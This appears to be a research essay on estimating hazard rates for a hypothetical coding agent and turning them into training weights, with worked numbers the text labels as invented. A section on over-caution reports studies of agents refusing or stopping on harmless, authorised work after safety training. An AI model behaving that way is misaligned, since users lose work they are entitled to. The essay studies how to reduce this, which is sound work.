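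The growth in turn length was smooth across model releases, so new models were not the only cause. A predecessor's rate can therefore go out of date while the predecessor is still in use. Suppose users' changing habits double a hazard's rate every three months while the agent stays the same. An average over the six months before a release would underestimate the rate over the 90 days after it by a factor of 2.7, and an average over the last month alone by a factor of 1.6.

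Extending the trend would be risky too. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February and the median turn stayed near 45 seconds. A January forecast that the longest turns would double in length again would have been wrong. More auto-approval does not directly raise the count for hazard B, because the target question covers commands even if the user approved them. It is better evidence that users trust the agent more and may soon connect it to more systems. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped paying attention.

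In newer data, the work itself has changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. One would expect an agent to touch production systems during deployment, so a count from October would probably understate hazard B by April. Claude again labelled the sessions, but automatic records confirmed code changes in more than 90% of those labelled as writing or changing code. The study excluded non-interactive use, in which nobody steers the agent and which makes up a substantial share of activity.

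### Adjusting the old rate

A developer can start from the old rate without assuming that nothing has changed by asking experts about each change separately:

new rate = old rate × change in task mix × change in steps per task × change in access

The company can partly calculate the first factor. Suppose Coder 1 met hazard B in production in 7 of every 1,000 tasks spent operating software and in 1.2 of every 1,000 other tasks. If operating software goes from 14% to 21% of tasks, as it did for Claude Code's sessions, the overall rate rises from 2.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 tasks, a factor of 1.2.

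Replaying old tasks gives a first estimate of the change in steps, but users may also give Coder 2 longer jobs. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt led to about 5 actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts, so a change in users alone could double the steps. Access (which systems users connect and what they let the agent do there) is the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on decisions customers haven't made yet.

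Suppose the panel gives these answers, with each factor lognormal.

| Factor (invented) | Median | Standard deviation of the logarithm | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task mix | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Change in steps per task | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 to 3.9 |
| Change in access | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 5.6 |

The medians multiply, and if the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add:

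median = 2 × 1.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 7.2 per 1,000 tasks

standard deviation of the logarithm = √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.94

90% range = 7.2 ÷ 4.7 to 7.2 × 4.7 ≈ 1.5 to 34

Three changes that each look modest have together more than tripled the estimate. Access accounts for 72% of the variance, so learning the exact task mix would barely narrow the range (to about 1.7–31), while halving the standard deviation for access would narrow it to about 2.5–21. The developer should therefore spend its time asking customers what they plan to connect to the agent.

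The analyst should do the multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman describe students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median estimate was 2,250, while the median for a group shown the numbers in ascending order was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. An expert who starts from 2 and applies three factors in her head has an easier problem, but she could also adjust too little.

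The independence assumption is as doubtful here as for the narrow questions about hazard B. If users trust Coder 2 more than the panel expects, they will give it more operational work, longer jobs and wider access. The next table assumes the same correlation between every pair of factors.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the logarithm | 90% range, per 1,000 tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.5 to 34 | 11 |
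| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 to 57 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 85 | 22 |

The mean, and with it the expected harm, doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the median stays at 7.2 in every row, so a developer who looked only at the median would miss the increase. Correlations can also be negative. If users run their longest jobs in isolated copies of their systems, the agent will have less access on jobs with more steps, and the range will shrink.

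Elaboration would help here too. The experts would first estimate users' trust, then estimate each factor at high and low trust. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* likewise adds shared causes to its model, but it leaves out one likely connection, that more attackers may try when success is more likely.

Another error is counting the same change twice because the factors' definitions overlap. A shift towards deployment work brings more access, and an expert might allow for that access under both task mix and access. To prevent this, the access question should cover only tasks of the same kind and length. The formula also has no factor for Coder 2's caution. If Coder 2 submits fewer irreversible commands than Coder 1 in replayed tasks, the developer should multiply the estimate by the ratio of Coder 2's rate to Coder 1's.

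### Hazards with no rate to multiply

Suppose Coder 2 can manage cloud accounts and Coder 1 could not. Coder 1's rate for deleting a customer's cloud server is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The developer has to estimate Coder 2's rate from narrower questions, such as how many customers will switch the feature on and how often the agent will submit a deletion when they do. It could also borrow a rate from another product, as the nuclear analysts of 1975 borrowed rates from pipelines, but it should then use a very wide range. Records of agents' work are sparse outside programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field contributed more than a few per cent.

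The rate is easier to estimate for a hazard that Coder 1 could have met but never did. If the hazard appeared in none of 20,000 sampled tasks, its rate was probably below 0.15 per 1,000 tasks (the 95% upper limit), and the experts can adjust that limit instead of the observed rate of zero.

Very common hazards need a different formula. If Coder 1 met a hazard in 400 of every 1,000 tasks, multiplying that rate by 3.6 would give an impossible 1,440 per 1,000. Multiplying the odds by 3.6 instead gives about 706 per 1,000.

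### A trial of showing and withholding

A randomised trial could settle when to show experts the old rate. For each hazard, the developer would randomly choose which experts see Coder 1's count before their first estimate and which see it afterwards, and keep the groups from talking until those estimates were in. After release, it would compare the groups' errors, measured as ratios to the true rate, and how often each group's ranges contained the true rate. Engineers who already know Coder 1's rates can't join the group that estimates without them, so the trial would need outsiders or staff with no access to the logs.

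The developer could measure the pull before release, because this requires only the difference between the groups' estimates, but it would need more than one hazard. Suppose ten experts see the count, ten don't, and the natural logarithms of their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of 0.45, about the same size as a pull from 7 to 4.6 on the log scale. Using ten hazards would reduce the standard error to 0.14 if all the answers were independent, but the reduction would be smaller in practice.

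Language models would make a cheaper panel for such a trial, because a new instance has no memory of a number shown to another instance. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations the same numbers, presented either as random or as coming from a reliable source. On the paper's index, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means estimates rose in proportion to it. With random numbers, the small model Qwen3 scored about 0.95 when it gave one estimate and 0.34 when it gave five weighted ones. The same change of format raised gpt-oss-120b's index from 0.04 to 0.20. These are descriptive averages over at most 50 questions, but they are a good reason to test each model separately and not assume that people would respond like any of them.

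It would take several releases to find out whether anchoring on the previous agent's rate makes estimates worse. When a release changes little, the old rate is hard to beat, as OpenAI's results for ChatGPT suggest, and experts who see it before estimating will do well even if they adjust far too little. When a release greatly widens the agent's access, adjusting too little will probably make their estimates too low. Before any counts arrive, the developer should therefore classify each release by how much access it adds. It should then report the results for each class separately, because a single average would mostly reflect how many minor updates the company shipped.

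## From an elicited distribution to training weights

The company's estimate for hazard B in production systems is a lognormal distribution with a median of 7.2 per 1,000 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.94 on the logarithmic scale. (All the numbers for Coder 2 are still invented.) Training software needs a single number, rather than a whole distribution, to set how much each hazardous episode counts, so somebody has to decide which number to take from the distribution.

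### Why the mean matters

Suppose hazardous and ordinary tasks each have an average loss, which covers both harm and work left undone. After release:

expected loss per task = rate × loss in a hazardous task + (1 − rate) × loss in an ordinary task

Each extra encounter adds the same amount, whether the rate is already 2 or 50 per 1,000. If the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 20, the expected loss is exactly what it would be if the company knew the rate was 11. The same is true of any distribution, so the company needs only the mean. For a lognormal curve:

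mean = 7.2 × exp(0.94² / 2) ≈ 11.2 per 1,000 tasks

A developer who used the median instead of the mean would underweight hazard B by 36%. As with hazard A, the mean depends heavily on the upper tail. Rates above 34 per 1,000 account for 24% of the mean.

The mean rate is enough to calculate expected harm only if rate and severity are uncorrelated. Users who trust Coder 2 more than expected may connect it to production more often and to more valuable data. If severity is also lognormal, and on the log scale it has a standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.5 with the rate, the expected harm is exp(0.5 × 0.94 × 1.0) ≈ 1.6 times the product of the two means.

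### Two experts a hundredfold apart

Pooling can change the mean far more than that. Take one expert whose mean rate is 1 in 10,000 tasks and another whose mean is 1 in 100:

arithmetic mean = (0.0001 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200

geometric mean = √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The choice changes the training weight by a factor of five. If the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the arithmetic mean. A million tasks would then contain either 100 or 10,000 encounters, for an average of 5,050. The simulations in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* average this way. Each run picks one expert at random and takes every input from that person, so answers that are high or low for the same reason also stay together.

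The geometric mean is easier to justify when both experts have seen the same evidence and their estimates differ only through random error on the log scale. Their errors then partly cancel, so the geometric mean is a good estimate of the distribution's median. To get the mean, the developer would still have to account for the upper tail.

The arithmetic mean also has a serious weakness, because the lower estimate barely affects it. If the first expert changed her answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the average would still be about 1 in 200. One person who misread "task" as "month of use" could therefore set the training weight alone. The facilitator should find out why two estimates differ by a factor of 100 before anyone averages them.

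### How often to show a hazard, and how much to count it

The training share determines how many hazardous episodes the agent sees, and the importance weight determines how much each one counts. Suppose the company puts hazard B in 10% of training episodes:

weight on a hazardous episode = 0.0112 / 0.10 = 0.112

weight on any other episode = 0.9888 / 0.90 ≈ 1.10

The training software multiplies each episode's contribution to the update by its weight. The average update is then the same as if hazards occurred at their deployed rate. The agent sees about nine times as many hazardous examples as it would at that rate, without learning that they are common.

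This method is older than language-model agents. Frank, Mannor and Precup developed it in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008) for simulators in which researchers can change how often a rare event happens but nothing else about it. Their examples included failing network links and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. *FIRE* extended the weights from judging a fixed policy to learning a better one. It also explains how learning at natural rates can go wrong, since a learner that rarely sees a server fail may learn that a backup isn't worth its storage cost. Corso, Kim and colleagues used a related kind of adaptive sampling in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) to estimate very small failure probabilities, which helps in evaluating autonomous systems.

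Frank and colleagues made two assumptions that fail for Coder 2. They assumed that the true rate is known, whereas Coder 2's developer has only an elicited distribution. They also assumed that rare events happen regardless of what the agent does, but the target question for hazard B counts commands that the agent submits. If the developer labelled training episodes by whether the agent submitted such a command, an agent that learned to stop before deleting anything would change the weights on its own training episodes. The developer should instead label an episode as hazardous if the task calls for a deletion and irreplaceable production data is within reach. The examples below assume that, before safety training, Coder 2 submits the command in nearly all such situations, so the rate of these situations is about equal to the rate of submitted commands.

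### Choosing the share

With correct weights, each kind of episode's share of training affects how noisy the update is but not its average. If the developer fixes the number of episodes of each kind, the noise is lowest when each kind's share is proportional to its rate in deployment multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of its loss.

Severity enters through the spread. Suppose Coder 2 fails 20% of ordinary tasks at a cost of 1 unit each, which gives a spread of 0.4. In hazard B it fails 1% of the time at a cost of 50 units, which gives a spread of about 5:

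best share for hazard B = (11.2 × 5) / (11.2 × 5 + 988.8 × 0.4) ≈ 12%

If a failure in hazard B cost only 1 unit, the best share would be 0.3%. It also changes as the agent improves.

| Failure rate in hazard B (invented) | Spread of harm, in units | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 36% |
| 1% | 5 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 4% |

Frank and colleagues set the share according to how much the rare events contribute to the average outcome. For an agent that fails 1% of the time in hazard B, their rule gives about 3%. This share is lower because the rule averages outcomes within each kind of episode, so it doesn't account for the variation among hazardous episodes, of which 99 in 100 go well and one loses 50 units.

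The exact share isn't critical. In this example, any share from 5% to 25% keeps the variance within about a tenth of the minimum, while training at the natural rate of 1.1% more than doubles it. These figures use the spread of harm as a stand-in for the spread of the training updates, which the developer would have to measure. If the estimated rate is wrong by a factor of three, the resulting error in the share therefore does little damage, but the weight is also wrong by a factor of three, and that does more.

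Some training algorithms also remove severity from the calculation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard with a method called GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task (eight in this case) and learns from the differences between their rewards. Standard GRPO divides those differences by their spread, so a group in which one attempt loses 50 units produces the same size of update as a group in which one attempt loses 1 unit. A developer using standard GRPO has to put severity back through the weight, which for hazard B becomes 0.112 × 50 = 5.6. At a failure rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure, which is another reason to oversample.

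### What happens without the correction

Many developers would find it simpler to oversample a hazard and leave out the weights. The cost of doing so depends on how clearly the agent can recognise the hazard. Suppose a cue, such as "prod" in a database's address, is 20 times as common in hazardous tasks as in ordinary ones. The odds of a hazard when the cue appears are:

in training: (10 / 90) × 20 ≈ 2.2, a 69% chance

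in deployment: (11.2 / 988.8) × 20 ≈ 0.23, an 18% chance

An agent that learned from the uncorrected mix would act as though the cue meant a hazard was probable. Whether it then stops too often depends on how much the user loses when it stops. If it goes ahead in a real case of hazard B, the expected harm is 1% × 50 = 0.5 units. Suppose stopping to ask prevents that harm but loses the user time worth 0.2 units. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard is above 40%, so an agent that puts the chance at 69% will stop and one that puts it at 18% will carry on.

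If the cue appears in 80% of hazardous tasks and 4% of ordinary ones, 1,000 deployed tasks contain about 9 hazardous tasks with the cue and 40 ordinary ones. If the agent stops at all of them, it loses 9.7 units of value and prevents 4.5 units of harm. Oversampling would have made the agent safer but worse overall, by about 5.2 units per 1,000 tasks.

The mix hardly matters when a cue is nearly conclusive. If a cue is 10,000 times as common in hazardous tasks as in safe ones, the chance of a hazard is above 99% under either mix. The weights matter most for ambiguous cases, which may be most of the cases where an agent asks permission.

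### Evidence on over-caution

Refusing a request is only one way an agent can be too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (2026) labels a step as safe but over-refusing when the agent treats harmless, authorised work as unsafe because of surface cues. For example, the agent might stop before a write the user authorised, or offer general safety advice instead of doing the work.

Most of the direct evidence that the training mix causes this comes from small models and malicious requests. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained models on both harmful tasks to refuse and benign tasks to complete. With the full mix, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 85.8% of harmful tasks, up from 21.6%, and 5.7% of benign ones, up from none. When the researchers removed the benign examples, its score on benign tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%, and it refused more of them. Removing a set of outside data moderately raised both correct and mistaken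 refusals, which the researchers attribute to a smaller proportion of benign data. This fits the cue example, but removing whole components is weak evidence about the difference between a 10% share and a 1% share.

*DataRx* (2026) varied the proportion of safety data more gradually while training three chat models on mathematics problems. As the models became safer, they generally refused more harmless prompts. Adding more examples from one safety data set sometimes made attacks more successful, possibly because the model had overfitted to a narrow range of risks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that reuse their own experience. Those that accumulated refusals of harmful tasks became safer but completed fewer benign tasks.

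*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) suggests that the proportion of safety data may matter less than which harmless examples accompany it. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on different numbers of safety examples, then added harmless prompts that seem harmful.

| Safety examples | Lookalikes | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
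| 600 | 0 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0 | 0.70% | 12.2% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |

Tripling the number of safety examples barely changed how often harmless prompts were refused, while adding 1,200 lookalikes cut those refusals by almost 90%. Adding the lookalikes also raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0.85% to 1.10%, or five more among 2,000 test prompts. The harmless test prompts were generated the same way as the lookalikes, so the benefit on real users' prompts could be smaller. But *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly found that 248 harmless examples, built from the cues in the harmful training data, reduced over-refusal better than about 22,000 general ones did.

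Lookalikes change how strongly a cue indicates a hazard, and importance weights correct the share of hazardous episodes. If Coder 2's developer adds enough harmless production tasks to make "prod" only twice as common in hazardous episodes as in the rest, the odds of a hazard when "prod" appears in a 10% mix are (10 / 90) × 2 ≈ 0.22 to 1, or a probability of 18%. That happens to be the right answer for deployment, even without weights. However, the developer would have to find and balance every misleading cue separately, whereas weights correct the share for all cues at once. Combining the two also requires care, because using full weights on top of these lookalikes would teach the agent to almost ignore the cue.

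None of these experiments tested importance weights on an agent facing ordinary hazards. They are good evidence that safety training can cause over-caution, and fairly good evidence that lookalikes reduce it. A developer can't use them to predict how much over-caution a given share will cause.

A developer can also reduce what the agent loses by being cautious. *Beyond Task Completion* counts a risky task as a success only if the agent completes it and meets the safety conditions, so stopping is not an easy way to score well. The researchers built 914 tasks with planted risks and kept 460 demonstrations in which the agent recognised the risk and still finished the job safely. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the agent ask for verification in sensitive cases instead of executing or refusing. If the penalty for a quick question to the user is 0.05 units instead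 of 0.2, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hazard is above 10%. Coder 2 should then ask at both 18% and 69%, so the error in the training mix no longer matters for this cue.

### Frequency, expected harm or the worst plausible rate

With several hazards, the developer also has to decide how to divide the emphasis among them. The table compares three rules for dividing it among hazard A, hazard B in production, and the deletion of cloud servers, which Coder 1 could not do. Hazard A has the lognormal distribution from the SHELF workshop. The distribution for cloud deletion has a median of 0.2 per 1,000 tasks and a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, which is large because the experts have very little evidence.

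| (invented; percentages rounded) | Hazard A | Hazard B in production | Cloud deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate per 1,000 tasks | 29 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| 95% quantile | 107 | 34 | 5.4 |
| Severity, in units | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Emphasis by frequency | 70% | 27% | 4% |
| Emphasis by frequency × severity | 4% | 84% | 11% |
| Emphasis by 95% quantile × severity | 5% | 82% | 13% |

The best argument for matching frequency is that it keeps the agent's picture of its work accurate. An auditor can later check the frequencies against Coder 2's logs, but can't use the logs to check whether a lost database is really 50 times as bad as an exposed key. Severity can go into the reward instead. But if the reward records only success or failure, matching frequency puts most of the emphasis on hazard A, which does little harm.

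Minimising expected harm means weighting each hazard by its frequency and severity. If the reward subtracts 50 units for a lost database, weighting by frequency alone already accounts for both. The developer has to put severity in either the reward or the weight, because a factor of 50 in each would make hazard B count 2,500 times. The reward is usually the better place, because a weight of 50 also multiplies the effect of everything else in the episode, including slow or clumsy work unrelated to the hazard.

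Supporters of guarding against the worst plausible rate can reply that an estimate of expected harm is only as reliable as the distribution behind it, and that experts' ranges are often too narrow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that its own estimates probably understate the total risk where the distribution has a fat tail, and recommends modelling tail risks separately. Fixed risk limits are another reason to guard against the worst plausible rate. The paper's example is the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing be rarer than one per billion flight hours. A company with a limit like this needs to be confident of staying under it, and can't tell from the mean how likely it is to exceed it. Harm also isn't always proportional to the number of incidents, since a tenth destroyed database in one week might end the company.

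Using the 95% quantile instead of the mean hardly changes each hazard's share of the emphasis. For a lognormal distribution, this quantile is never more than 3.9 times the mean, because a longer tail raises the mean as well. Here it is between 3.0 and 3.7 times the mean for all three hazards. The shares would change more if the company had measured one hazard precisely and was guessing about another, or if it chose a more extreme quantile. With the 99% quantile, cloud deletion's share rises to 23%.

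The worst-case rule has a larger effect on the balance between hazards and ordinary work. If the company weights hazard B as though its rate were 34 per 1,000, the agent will learn that the "prod" cue means a 41% chance of a hazard, just above the break-even point of 40%. It will therefore stop at the cue, causing all the needless stops that the importance weights were supposed to prevent. The rule also gives extra weight to the hazards the experts understand least, and an expert who wants more training on a particular hazard can get it by widening her range.

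Expected harm therefore seems the best default for Coder 2. The worst-case rule makes more sense for a hazard with a fixed limit, provided the company also measures how many needless stops the rule causes.

This is hard to compare with what developers do. OpenAI describes the conflicting edits in GPT-5.3-Codex's training but does not give the share of episodes with such edits or a rule for weighting them. Some developers publish the proportions of whole subject areas in their training mix, but none appears to have published how it weights individual hazards, though a limited search could have missed one.

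### Updating the weights after release

Once Coder 2 has users, the company can combine the experts' estimate with real counts. A gamma distribution makes this easy, because it behaves like a record of imaginary tasks to which the company can add real ones. Matching the mean and variance of hazard B's lognormal distribution gives:

imaginary encounters = 1 / (exp(0.94²) − 1) ≈ 0.70

imaginary tasks = 0.70 / 0.0112 ≈ 62

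The whole elicitation is worth about as much as watching 62 tasks. Suppose the company then finds 6 encounters in the first 2,000 real tasks:

new rate = (0.70 + 6) / (62 + 2,000) ≈ 3.2 per 1,000 tasks

The count alone would give 3.0, so the experts' mean of 11.2 has almost no influence. The 90% range narrows from 1.5–34 to about 1.5–5.5 per 1,000, and the weight on a hazardous episode at a 10% share falls from 0.112 to 0.032. A gamma curve can't match every feature of a lognormal one, but the mismatch makes little difference to the result. If the company matched the median and the spread on the log scale instead, the elicitation would count as much as about 170 tasks and the new rate would be 3.5.

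The calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that early users are typical. If all 2,000 tasks came from five cautious companies, they would contain much less information than 2,000 tasks from separate users. The company could then count them as fewer tasks or wait for a broader sample.

The experts' estimate keeps its influence much longer for a rarer hazard. If the mean is one per million tasks and the relative uncertainty is the same as for hazard B, the estimate carries as much weight as data from 0.70 / 0.000001 = 700,000 real tasks. After that many tasks with no encounter, the estimate would only have halved. At 20,000 tasks a day, real data would match the weight of the experts' estimate in under five minutes for hazard B, but in five weeks for the rarer hazard. Elicitation therefore has its most lasting influence on the rarest hazards, which are also the ones on which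 experts get the least feedback.

The estimate for hazard B still had some value, because the company had to train Coder 2 before it had any counts. New training weights don't affect an agent already in use until the company retrains it.

### How precise do the rates need to be?

An agent trained with correct weights would stop at the "prod" cue only if the company assumed a rate above about 32 per 1,000. Any lower assumed rate leads to the same behaviour, so overestimating the true rate of 11.2 by a factor of 2.8 adds no loss, while overestimating it by a factor of 3 adds 5.2 units of loss per 1,000 tasks. A real agent encounters many cues of different strengths, which would turn this step into a gradual curve that nobody seems to have measured.

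Coder 2's developer could train copies of a smaller agent in the same environments. It would keep hazard B at 10% of training episodes and set the weights as though the deployed rate were 1.1, 3.7, 11, 34 or 112 per 1,000. The highest rate is close to the training share, so it applies almost no correction. In further runs, the developer would keep the assumed rate at 11 per 1,000 and change the training share to 3% or 30%, adjusting the weights to match. If importance weighting works as it should in theory, these last runs should differ only by noise. They might differ more, because a large network that fits every training episode almost perfectly has little loss left for the weights to act on.

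The company would measure each copy's failures in hazardous tasks and needless stops in ordinary ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a suitable format, pairing tasks in which the agent should act with tasks in which it should hold back. Its generator can produce new tasks, so the company could avoid testing the agent on anything it had seen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in needless stops from 4% to 5%, the company would need roughly 6,700 ordinary tasks per setting.

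Each setting would also need several training runs. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), ten runs that differed only in random seed all produced agents that asked for help in at least 97.9% of risky states. The agents differed in how often they asked in safe states, and one did so 19.3% of the time. With a single run per setting, the company could easily mistake such random variation for an effect of the assumed rate. Five runs for each of the seven settings would make 35, which is why the experiment needs a small agent, even though a larger one may respond differently to the weights.

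The company can use the results without knowing hazard B's true rate, because it can calculate each copy's expected loss from the two kinds of error for any true rate it considers plausible. If copies trained on assumed rates of 3.7 and 34 do almost as well as the copy trained on 11 when the true rate is 11, an estimate within a factor of three is good enough, and the company would do better to put its remaining effort into lookalikes. If the loss rises steeply on either side of 11, a larger panel or a longer period of staged internal use would be worth paying for.
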